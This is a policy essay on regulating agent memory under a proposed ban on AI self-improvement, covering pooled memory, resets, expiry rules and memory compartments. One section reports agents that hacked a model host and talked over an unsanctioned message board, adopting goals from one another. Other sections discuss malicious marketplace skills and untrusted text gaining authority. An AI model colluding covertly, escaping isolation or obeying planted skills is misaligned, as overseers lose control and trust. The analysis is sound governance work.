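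When a user assigns Gemini a task, it may work on a remote computer where, according to Google, it "saves and executes .md files, code and other information". Skill folders contain the same kinds of files, so one consumer account can hold both a dietary preference and a program that the agent runs. Customers also use memory to configure chatbots. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complains that a change to ChatGPT disrupted entries that had served as "a lightweight configuration layer".

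An exemption for consumer products would cover all of this. A company could then let its agent accumulate skills freely by selling it as an assistant on a monthly subscription. New York's legislators seem to have noticed a similar weakness in their 2025 law, which excludes systems according to how companies design and market them. The 2026 bill exempts customer-service and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. A ban could likewise make its exemption depend on what the product can do.

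A ban could exempt memory only in chatbots without tools. But this would exclude almost every current product, since even web search is a tool, and ChatGPT uses remembered details such as a user's location to write better search queries. It would also be odd for a preference for vegetarian food to be exempt when the chatbot suggested a recipe but restricted when it ordered the groceries.

Another way is to exempt preferences and restrict procedures, but many entries are both. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes", which expresses a preference as an instruction. A team's definition of its metrics is both a fact about the team and a rule for calculating them.

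The origin of an entry is a better guide. The vegetarian told ChatGPT about her diet and the manager told Claude how her team works, so each chatbot was recording what its user wanted, but the refund agent worked out its rule from a failed attempt. An exemption could cover what users say about themselves and their work, and what the chatbot infers about them, but not methods that an agent develops by trying things and keeping what succeeds. Inferences about users can be wrong. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, acknowledges this with the example of a father whose many photos at a golf course suggest that he loves golf, when he is there for his son. But such mistakes don't make the system more capable.

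This line also has a gap, because users can import memories from other companies' assistants. Gemini has supported this since March 2026, as Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced. An imported procedure that a stronger agent had worked out would look like something the user had supplied. Companies would have to record where imported entries came from, but they often couldn't know this for plain text copied from elsewhere.

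In any case, the exemption should not cover training. A user who lets ChatGPT remember her diet has agreed to better meal suggestions, but the same account settings may also allow OpenAI to train on her chats and on what ChatGPT has remembered. A law could adopt Google's distinction between consulting personal data and training on it. Gemini consults a connected Gmail inbox or photo library to answer questions, but Google doesn't train directly on either. It does train on prompts and answers after filtering out or obscuring personal data. In Woodward's example, a model learns how to look up a licence plate without learning the number. This filtering protects the driver's privacy, but it doesn't serve a ban on self-improvement, because it removes a harmless number and still lets training add the skill of finding it to the model's weights.

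## Memory kept for one user and memory pooled across many agents

Pooled memory is a store that many agents, or many users' agents, write to and read from. When a chatbot remembers that a user is vegetarian, only the answers she receives change. But if a shop's refund agent saves a note about asking for an approval code in a store that thousands of other agents read, all of them can ask for one the next day. A pooled note can affect far more decisions than a private one, even if the text is the same and no weights change. For a ban on self-improvement, the number of agents that share a lesson may therefore matter more than whether it is stored as text, code or weights.

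### The arithmetic of sharing

Suppose 1,000 agents each carry out 10 tasks a day. A shared store would give every agent 10,000 new experiences a day to draw on, instead of the 10 it would have from its own tasks. An agent with a separate memory would need 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to accumulate that many.

The difference is greatest for rare events. If a fault in the payment system affects one refund in 5,000, the 1,000 agents together will encounter it about twice a day, while a single agent has a 6 per cent chance of encountering it in a month.

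Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) at Kioxia, a maker of memory chips, tested pooled memory on a small scale in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*. Ten agents worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, sharing their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them. Their success rate reached 62 per cent after 50 questions each, while an agent working alone needed 500 attempts to reach the same rate.

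The total was 500 attempts in both cases, so the amount of experience in the store mattered rather than the number of agents that had supplied it. The test also favoured sharing, because an agent could often look up how another had answered the same question.

### Why useful learning grows more slowly

Many of the 10,000 daily experiences will repeat one another. Suppose there are K lessons to learn and each task reveals one of them at random. After n tasks, the expected number of different lessons is

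K · (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

If K is 2,000, the results are:

| Time | One agent alone | Pool of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 1,987 |
| 10 days | 98 | 2,000 |
| 100 days | 787 | 2,000 |

The pool has about 200 times as many lessons as the single agent after one day, but only 2.5 times as many after 100 days. Real lessons aren't equally common, and new ones appear as software changes, so a real pool would keep growing for longer.

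Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, observed a similar decline. They divided recorded tasks on real websites among 20 simulated users. When users had no experience of the website they needed, sharing raised the success rate per step by 4.1 percentage points over the user's own memory. When they had relevant experience for about half of the tasks, the gain was 1.3 points, and when they had it for nearly all tasks, there was no gain.

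A larger pool can be worse than a smaller one. In a coding test, Hu and colleagues compared a pool that software could revise and prune with one that only grew. Agents scored higher with the edited pool in all three trials, though it held only 1 to 40 entries and the growing pool reached 462 to 493. Outdated lessons can also do more harm in a shared pool, since a note about an old refund limit would mislead 1,000 agents instead of one. But the pool can also spread the correction as soon as one agent notices the change.

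Searching a large store is harder too. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), agents choose well among 16 to 64 skills, less well among about 128, and much worse among 256 unless the library has extra structure to guide the search. Much of the difficulty comes from similar skills. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), adding one close competitor for each skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 per cent. Pools will contain many such competitors, because different agents write up the same lesson in slightly different words. Agents may also fail to use any skill, which *Skill-Use* (2026) found to be the most common failure in its larger libraries.

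Better search recovers part of the loss. *SkillZip* (2026) searches sections of skills instead of whole skills. With 100,000 skills, it ranked the right one first 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for an earlier method. With 200 skills, its lead was only 6 points.

The measured effects of sharing are modest and sometimes negative. The experience bank in *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) raised average scores by 1.7 to 4.9 points in four agent set-ups without changing the agents' models. In one comparison in *CoMem* (2026), a team of agents solving planning problems scored 67.8 without memory and 59.5 with a conventional shared memory. *CoMem*'s own design, which keeps each agent's experience private and pools only validated lessons, beat having no memory by 4.7 points on average on the same kind of problem. These effects are far smaller than the thousandfold increase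 in available experience, but none of the experiments involved thousands of agents.

### From one user to all of a provider's customers

Most real designs fall between memory kept for one user and memory shared by all agents. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, a preliminary report from IBM, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) propose a common software layer between agents and their storage that could support many such designs. Each memory would have a scope, such as one user, a team or a project, and would stay private until someone deliberately published it. The layer would also record which user, agent, model or past task the memory came from. Before storing a new entry, the software would decide whether to add it, merge it with an old one, replace the old one, quarantine it or reject it.

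Their example shows why a team might want to share memory. After a failure, a coding agent learns that one service's test configuration must never be copied into the live system. If the lesson stays in one developer's memory store, her colleagues' agents can repeat the mistake, and the lesson is lost when she switches tools.

IBM's working version already has separate stores, visibility settings and provenance records, but not role-based permissions or full audit trails. It also lets an agent publish an entry mid-task. A regulator who relied on memories being private by default would want a person to approve publication. The report's tests compare an agent with memory to one without, so they don't measure the benefit of sharing memories between users.

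A company's employees share many procedures but have different preferences. Hu and colleagues designed ShareMem for this case. It pools methods and keeps each user's preferences separate. A shared entry might be an instruction to check which naming style the user wants, which the agent then looks up in that user's own memory. This protects personal information, but the pool contains exactly the procedures that would be relevant to a ban on self-improvement.

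In a public skill marketplace, by contrast, any number of agents may install a skill written by one author. Authors and readers may not know one another, and their circumstances may differ. *MemCo* (2026) points out that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment. For example, the shop's $500 rule would be wrong in a shop with a $200 limit. A more general version, "Check whether large refunds need a second code," would work in both.

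The widest design pools experience from all of a provider's customers. In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated this at Alibaba for six days with eight users, who only had to use their agents as normal. Every night, a central agent read all their sessions and grouped them by the skill used. It compared successes with failures, then rewrote skills or created new ones. The system tested each new version against the old one on tasks from that day and sent whichever version did better to every user's agent.

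| Type of task | Day 1 | Day 6 | Last increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | Day 2 |
| Search | 22.7% | 34.6% | Day 4 |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | Day 2 |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% | Day 5 |

Six of the 19 batches of changes passed the gate, the last on the third night. Some of the lessons were simple, such as checking that a file exists before reading it. Two of the five increases followed nights when the skills hadn't changed, so part of the improvement was probably chance. Ma and colleagues also compared results with the first day's, not with those of eight agents that each learned alone, so the table doesn't show how much pooling contributed.

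### Errors and malicious entries

Sharing memory increases the harm a bad entry can do. If a false refund rule stays with one agent, it can affect at most 10 tasks a day, but in the pool it could affect 10,000.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from public marketplaces. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a snapshot of 98,380, or about one in 630. A single actor accounted for 54 per cent of the malicious activity. The platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them, but removal doesn't delete copies people have already installed.

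Security checks before listing miss many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven marketplaces, and its reviewers confirmed 400 malicious skills. Of these, 262 were in three marketplaces that already ran security checks or claimed to. Malicious skills can also return after removal. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found 76 on one marketplace and observed that attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors.

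Provenance records would help here because an operator could use them to trace and withdraw every entry from a bad source. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found much more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it or recovering from errors. The rarest ability was undoing the effects of a bad entry.

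People planted the marketplace skills deliberately, so these studies don't show how often honest mistakes spread. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence from a version of their system in which agents could see other users' preferences as hints. The researchers labeled the hints with their source and told agents not to treat them as the current user's wishes, but some agents applied them anyway. Poor experience also did more damage when shared. Replacing human demonstrations with records of agents' own attempts lowered performance by 5.9 points with shared memory and 1.5 points with memory kept for one user. Part of that difference arises because the private memories had held nothing from the relevant website in the first place.

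### The message board of July 2026

All these designs assume that a developer decides what agents share, but agents have also pooled information without permission. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they cited an OpenAI incident in which agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents in that incident used an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

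Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI blamed the incident on four patterns of behaviour, including "unauthorized communication" and "agents adopting goals from one another". OpenAI also described the message boards as persistent, so they could serve as a memory store though nobody had designed them as one.

A legal definition of pooled memory would therefore have to cover any place where several agents can write something that others later read, even if the product has no feature by that name. The incident also shows that a pool can spread goals as well as methods. It is weaker evidence about how much agents learn from one another, since a count of messages doesn't show how many were useful. These agents were also under evaluation, so customers' assistants might not behave the same way.

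### Exempting memory kept for one user

Suppose a ban exempted memory that serves one user and restricted memory pooled across users. The table shows how the ban would apply to several arrangements in which each agent does 10 tasks a day.

| Arrangement | Tasks feeding the store each day | Agents reading it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user with one agent | 10 | 1 | Exempt |
| A team of ten, each with one agent | 100 | 10 | Restricted |
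| A provider with 1,000 customers | 10,000 | 1,000 | Restricted |
| One user with 1,000 agents | 10,000 | 1,000 | Exempt |

The rule would cover systems like SkillClaw, in which software turns many people's experience into new skills for everyone. It would not cover ordinary chatbot memory, and it would limit how far a false or malicious entry could spread.

The last two rows describe the same amount of learning, but the rule restricts only one of them. If the law counted a company as one user, a laboratory with thousands of research agents could pool everything they learned. In the experiment by Yamanaka and colleagues, a store of 500 attempts from one agent was as useful as a store of 500 attempts from ten agents. This suggests that the exception for a single user matters, since one user could get the same result as a pool by running a single very fast agent.

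The rule would also miss lessons that a provider trained into its next model, since they would reach every customer without a shared store.

The rule would hurt small firms more than large ones, because small firms have less experience of their own. If each agent does 10 tasks a day, a firm with one agent would learn from only those 10, while a competitor with 1,000 agents could lawfully learn from 10,000. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, sharing helped most when users lacked relevant experience.

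The most serious drawback is that safety fixes couldn't spread between agents. Suppose the payment fault that affects one refund in 5,000 causes a harmful mistake, which an agent avoids after making it once. If the 1,000 agents belong to different users and each has to learn from its own failure, about 518 will make the mistake within a year. If they share lessons every night, about two will make it on the first day, and the rest can avoid it from then on.

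Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by counting the tasks that feed a store rather than the people who use it. A limit of 1,000 tasks a day, for example, would not affect the team of ten but would restrict both the provider and the user with 1,000 agents. Stores that exchange entries would have to count as one, or an operator could split a large pool into small ones and copy notes between them. The limit would also need to cover stores with few contributors and many readers, such as marketplaces, where little experience goes into a skill but a bad one can reach many agents.

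Above the limit, the law could still allow an entry to spread once a person had approved it and the operator had recorded where it came from. This would be better than an exception for "safety fixes", because a warning about a payment fault also makes an agent better at its job, and companies would describe many improvements as safety fixes. Review might be manageable, since SkillClaw accepted six batches of changes in six days, although it had only eight users. Reviewers should also have less to do as a pool matures. In the example with 2,000 lessons, they would check 1,987 new ones on the first day but only 13 on the second, provided the software had already removed the duplicates.

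## Resets, expiry dates and separate memory compartments

Limits on pooled memory restrict how many agents can learn from a stored lesson. A law could also restrict how long an agent keeps a lesson, or what work it may use the lesson for. The harness could wipe the memory store after every task, delete each entry after a fixed time, or keep separate stores for different users, tasks or levels of privilege.

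### Two precedents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a range of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. The usual picture at the time was a single agent that kept rewriting itself. Drexler argued that this picture confused competence with learning because the two go together in people. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems, and developers routinely release AI systems that work without learning. One of the ways he listed to constrain such systems is to restart them from a saved state to control what information they keep.

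Drexler expected developers to keep improving AI by collecting data from many copies of a system, building an upgraded version centrally and testing it before release. Resets would therefore move learning from the agent to its developers. This would satisfy a ban based on autonomy as long as people ran the process, but an automated pipeline that learned from the logs every night would restore the autonomous learning that the resets had removed.

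Microsoft imposed a cruder limit in February 2023. Its new Bing chatbot had given strange and sometimes hostile replies in long conversations, and Microsoft said that very long ones could confuse the model. The company capped conversations at five exchanges, after which the user had to start again with an empty context. The cap was easy to check by counting, but it made the product less useful. Within days, Microsoft raised the cap to six because users wanted longer conversations.

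### Wiping memory after each task

To build a reset, a developer saves an approved copy of the agent's files. The harness starts every task from that copy and discards all changes at the end. The refund agent could still discover in March that large refunds need a second code and use that for the rest of the case. But the $800 refund two weeks later would fail just as the $620 one had.

In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues name five properties that such agents should have and that an agent satisfies "vacuously" by resetting. For the refund note, they would mean the following:

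- Authority never grows unnoticed. If the shop withdraws the agent's permission to issue large refunds, the note must not lead the agent to issue them anyway.
- Scope never widens unnoticed. A note about refunds at one shop must not affect exchanges, or refunds at another shop.
- Deletion reaches every copy. Deleting the note must also remove its embedding and any summary that repeats the $500 rule.
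- Entries keep a record of their origin. A summary that includes the rule must still show that it came from a failed $620 refund.
- Actions can be traced and rolled back. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the shop must be able to find the refunds that relied on it and repair the damage.

An agent that keeps nothing between tasks has no old entries that could violate these rules. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 66 deal with how agents that do keep entries can forget them, and only 27 deal with any form of rollback.

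However, a reset undoes only changes inside the agent. It can't recover a refund the agent has already paid, and it may cause a second payment. Ding and colleagues describe this hazard in agents that restart from a saved state. The agent words its request slightly differently the second time, so the outside service treats it as new. To prevent this, the payment system needs its own record of completed refunds.

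Such records can carry information past a reset, because the agent can read them and may be able to write to them. If it types "needs a second code" into the comments on an order, it may read that note next time. The shop can't wipe its order records, so it would have to either stop the agent from writing free text in them or accept that the agent has some memory.

An inspector could check the agent's own files by computing a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any file changes. The hash at the start of each task should match that of the approved copy. The inspector would also need a list of every outside place where the agent can write, and a definition of a task. Without that definition, a six-month coding project could count as one task and never trigger a reset. A cap on the number of steps, like Microsoft's cap on exchanges, would prevent this.

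Losing lessons does more harm when they are hard to rediscover. Voyager without its library still succeeded in nearly all its attempts at new tasks, though more slowly. The refund agent would repeat its failed call on every large refund until an employee added the rule to its standing instructions. Adding rules this way would preserve most of the benefit, but a person would have to find and approve each lesson.

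A reset sometimes improves performance. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed fewer bugs with memory than without it, and agents with outdated experience often did worse than agents with none. The coding agent tested by Shao and colleagues refused nearly all harmful requests until it received the notes from its own ordinary work, so a reset would also have made it safer.

### Deleting entries after a fixed time

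An expiry date lets an agent learn for a while but limits how much it can accumulate. With a 30-day limit, an agent that does 10 tasks a day never holds more than about 300 tasks' worth of experience. If a refund threshold changes, a note giving the old one can mislead the agent for at most 30 days.

The harness can enforce the time limit by dating each entry and deleting it after 30 days. Suppose the agent writes the refund note on day 0, and on day 29 the harness condenses recent notes into a summary that includes the $500 rule. The harness deletes the note on day 30, but the summary has its own date and lasts until day 59. If the harness writes a new summary from the old one on day 58, the $500 rule lasts until day 88. Repeated summaries can preserve the rule indefinitely, although no file exceeds the limit.

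Derived entries therefore have to inherit the date:

expiry of a derived entry = earliest expiry among its sources

Under this rule the summary expires on day 30, one day after the harness wrote it. The newer notes it drew on are still valid, so the harness can write a new summary from them.

The rule also needs a definition of a source. Suppose on day 20 the agent reads the note, requests a code before a large refund and saves a record of its success, which also contains the lesson. If the harness treats that record as new experience, every use renews the lesson. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) proposes a strict definition that prevents this, in which an entry's sources are everything in the model's context when it wrote the entry. The record from day 20 then expires with the note on day 30, and the agent has to learn the lesson again from another failed refund.

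For a common lesson, this expiry causes roughly one failure a month. The effect is worse for rare lessons. An agent that handles 10 refunds a day would see the payment fault that affects one refund in 5,000 about once every 500 days, so its note about the fault would almost always expire before the agent needed it.

A developer could reduce this loss by making expiry depend on use. Suresh Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026), in *MemArchitect*, adapt a formula from software for learning with flashcards. The strength of an entry after t days is

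R = 1 / (1 + (19/9) · t/S)

where S measures how durable the entry is. The system deletes entries when R falls below 0.3, which happens when t reaches about 1.1 times S. If S is 30 days, an unused entry lasts about 33 days. Each successful use increases S, however, so a refund note in regular use might never expire. That may suit a shop, but it doesn't limit learning, because the agent keeps exactly the lessons that work.

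Even with this gentler rule, the system did worse on some tests than MemOS, which keeps all its logs. With Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 27.1 per cent of questions about the timing of past events correctly, compared with 72.0 per cent for MemOS. On questions about single facts, it scored 53.2 per cent and MemOS scored 74.0 per cent. It did better than MemOS on the other two kinds of question, by 4.1 and 11.3 percentage points. The two systems differ in many ways, but Suresh Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower timing score to the deletion of details that came up only once.

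Some products only make old entries harder to retrieve. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this forgetting and distinguishes it from deletion, which changes what remains stored, active or recoverable. A law that sets an expiry date for agent memory should require deletion, because an unusual request could still retrieve a forgotten entry.

### Finding the copies

The 30-day rule works only if deletion reaches the summaries. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in chat histories, had a model summarise the chats, and then tested ways of deleting the codes. When they deleted only the original text, they could still extract about 20 per cent of the codes through the summaries, the same share as when they deleted nothing. Most codes had never made it into a summary. When they also rewrote,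 removed or redacted the affected summaries, they recovered none. This part of the study used only 50 chat histories, and random codes are easier to trace than lessons, which a summary can rephrase.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, added a control that would be useful to an inspector. For each of 200 invented users, they gave one agent a secret, let the harness build a summary and deleted the original record. A second agent went through the same steps without ever receiving the secret. They then asked both agents for it and calculated

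effect of the exposure = recovery rate after deletion − recovery rate without exposure

The first agent revealed 68 per cent of the secrets, and 64 per cent in a second set of 200 users. The control agent revealed none. The summary in this test was a word-for-word copy of the records, so these rates measure how readily a model reveals a surviving copy, not how often ordinary summaries contain one. In another test, no complete copy survived, but three parts of each secret remained in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed 62 to 99 per cent of these secrets.

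Removing all summaries that drew on the deleted record and rebuilding them from the remaining records reduced recovery of the deleted content to zero. This required a complete list of each summary's sources, which the test harness kept but many real systems don't.

An inspector could test any of the three limits in the same way. She could plant an arbitrary rule in a test copy of the refund agent, wait for the reset or expiry date, and compare the copy with one that had never received the rule. If none of 200 planted rules survives, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true survival rate for rules of that kind is below about 1.5 per cent. She should read the full replies, because automatic scores can be wrong. When the requested answer format didn't match the scoring program, the program recorded no leaks for two models whose replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. She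 also can't assume that a fact has been deleted because the agent works well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a task while a deleted fact still influences its answer.

A behavioural test can miss copies that the agent doesn't currently use. Ameur and colleagues found that the delete operation in mem0, an open-source memory program, writes the text of a deleted entry into a history table. Backups and unused parts of a database can hold further copies. Their system, Linera, encrypts the entries so that nobody has to find every copy. Each original entry has its own key, and the key for a derived entry depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying the refund note's key makes the note and every summary and record derived from it unreadable, even in backups.

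A test of Linera used ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets and assumed an attacker who later obtains every file and all the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had its own key but no link to its source, and none with Linera. The method can't erase text that someone copied out before the deletion, or a fact that the user also mentioned elsewhere.

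Strict deletion also removes a lot of harmless material. If a harness forgets a random share p of the original messages, the chance that a summary with f source messages survives is about

(1 − p)^f

When the harness forgets 1 per cent of messages, a summary of four messages survives 96 per cent of the time, and a summary of 100 messages survives 37 per cent. In the experiment, forgetting 1 per cent of messages destroyed 3.8 per cent of the derived entries when the model worked from four messages at a time, and 73.0 per cent when it summarised whole sessions and read earlier summaries. Answers based on the smaller entries were also better.

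An expiry rule needn't be this destructive, because a harness can limit each summary to messages of the same age, which expire together. It would have to keep older summaries out of the model's context when the model writes new ones. *Stashbird* (2026) describes another way to reduce the loss. When a user deletes a conversation, the system keeps facts that other conversations also support, and it withholds affected summaries from searches until it has rewritten them. For the refund rule, this would be safe only if the other conversations had supplied the rule independently, which excludes cases handled with the note in context.

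Deletion conflicts with the need for evidence. A shop that wants to restore its agent's memory or investigate a bad refund needs old copies. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes a system, Kumiho, that keeps every old version for audit but excludes outdated ones from normal searches. Such an archive would violate a privacy rule that requires the information to be deleted. A ban on self-improvement could allow the archive if neither the agent nor anyone training a model could use it, for example if an independent auditor controlled access to it.

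### Separate compartments

Compartments limit where an agent can use a lesson. Separate stores for each user keep one customer's address out of another's conversation, and separate stores for each task keep the refund note from affecting exchanges. Separation by privilege keeps untrusted text away from agents with dangerous powers. If a customer writes "Refunds below $5,000 need no code," that sentence may belong in the complaint record, but not in the refund agent's store of procedures.

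A developer can build compartments as separate databases and give each agent the password to only one of them. This is the stronger design because, as Drexler argues, a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. An inspector can check the separation by reviewing the passwords and permissions. A simpler design keeps all entries in one database, labels them, and filters them by label before the model reads them. The inspector then has to trust the labels and test the filter.

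Summaries can break either design. If a program summarizes refund notes and complaints together, a customer's false claim may become part of a shop-wide procedure. Ding and colleagues warn that untrusted material can gain authority this way, and that linked notes can lead a search to entries outside the user's permissions. A summary should therefore take the narrowest scope, the lowest level of trust and the earliest date found among its sources.

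*Memory, Know Your Place* (Hu, Shuai and Chien, 2026) tests a filter of this kind in PLACE, a system that adds two controls to mem0. The writing control applies each update, such as a new flight time, then reads the store back to confirm that the old value is no longer active. The reading control checks whether an entry fits the question's subject, scope and date before the model receives it. Neither control can replace the other, because a correct entry may still not fit the question.

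The researchers ran every combination on one series of 302 exchanges across four conversations. They checked the store 105 times and asked 48 questions. To detect leaks, they gave the agent pairs of histories that differed only in material irrelevant to the question. If the meaning of the answer changed, the irrelevant material had leaked into it. They counted only pairs where the store held the correct facts for the question. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B.

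| Controls | Accuracy of the store, 0 to 1 | Leaks | Accuracy of answers, 0 to 1 | Store, entries supplied and answer all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | 2 of 28 | 0.682 | 0% |
| Writing only | 1.000 | 6 of 48 | 0.793 | 42% |
| Reading only | 0.488 | 0 of 28 | 0.653 | 0% |
| Both | 1.000 | 0 of 48 | 0.713 | 67% |

Leaks occurred even when the store was correct, and a good filter could not fix wrong entries in the store. An inspector who checked only the files or only the answers would have missed one of these faults.

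The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers supplied trusted descriptions of each update and question, so PLACE didn't have to work out what a user meant. Zero leaks in 48 pairs is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6 per cent. With a correct store, adding the reading control lowered answer accuracy from 0.793 to 0.713, although in a smaller model it raised accuracy from 0.618 to 0.654.

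Compartments can improve performance when a lesson does harm outside its own field, as the instruction about boundary errors did in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. But they make agents learn some lessons several times. If exchanges above $500 also need a code, the agent must discover this separately. Compartments also don't limit what accumulates inside each one, so an agent confined to AI research could build up a large library of methods for training models.

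### Deleting a file and removing a lesson from weights

If the refund note and all entries derived from it are removed, a frozen model behaves as if the agent had never written them. An inspector can easily test this by running the same model with a store that never contained the note.

Removing a lesson from a model's weights, which researchers call machine unlearning, is not as simple. Ideally, the model would behave as if it had never been trained on the lesson. The direct way to achieve this is to repeat the training without the lesson, and an exact control for the inspector's test requires the same expensive run. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, but Ding and colleagues report several difficulties with them. When a model goes through several stages of training, the result of unlearning depends on the order of the stages, so exact removal requires the full training history.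 Rephrased questions can recover a supposedly unlearned concept. A dishonest provider can also pass a verification test while retaining the data.

A provider could also cheat with files by keeping a hidden copy. But the copy affects the agent only when the harness supplies it, and an inspector can check the harness and its logs for that. A lesson left in the weights can influence any response without appearing in a log. The main exception is a detachable adapter trained on a single lesson.

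None of the three limits on memory stores covers distillation. If a company distils its agent's notes into a new model on day 29, the harness can delete every note on day 30 and the lessons will remain in the model. An expiry rule could treat the new model as a derived entry, but the company would then have to withdraw it a day after training it. Forbidding training on any entry that has an expiry date would be more practical.
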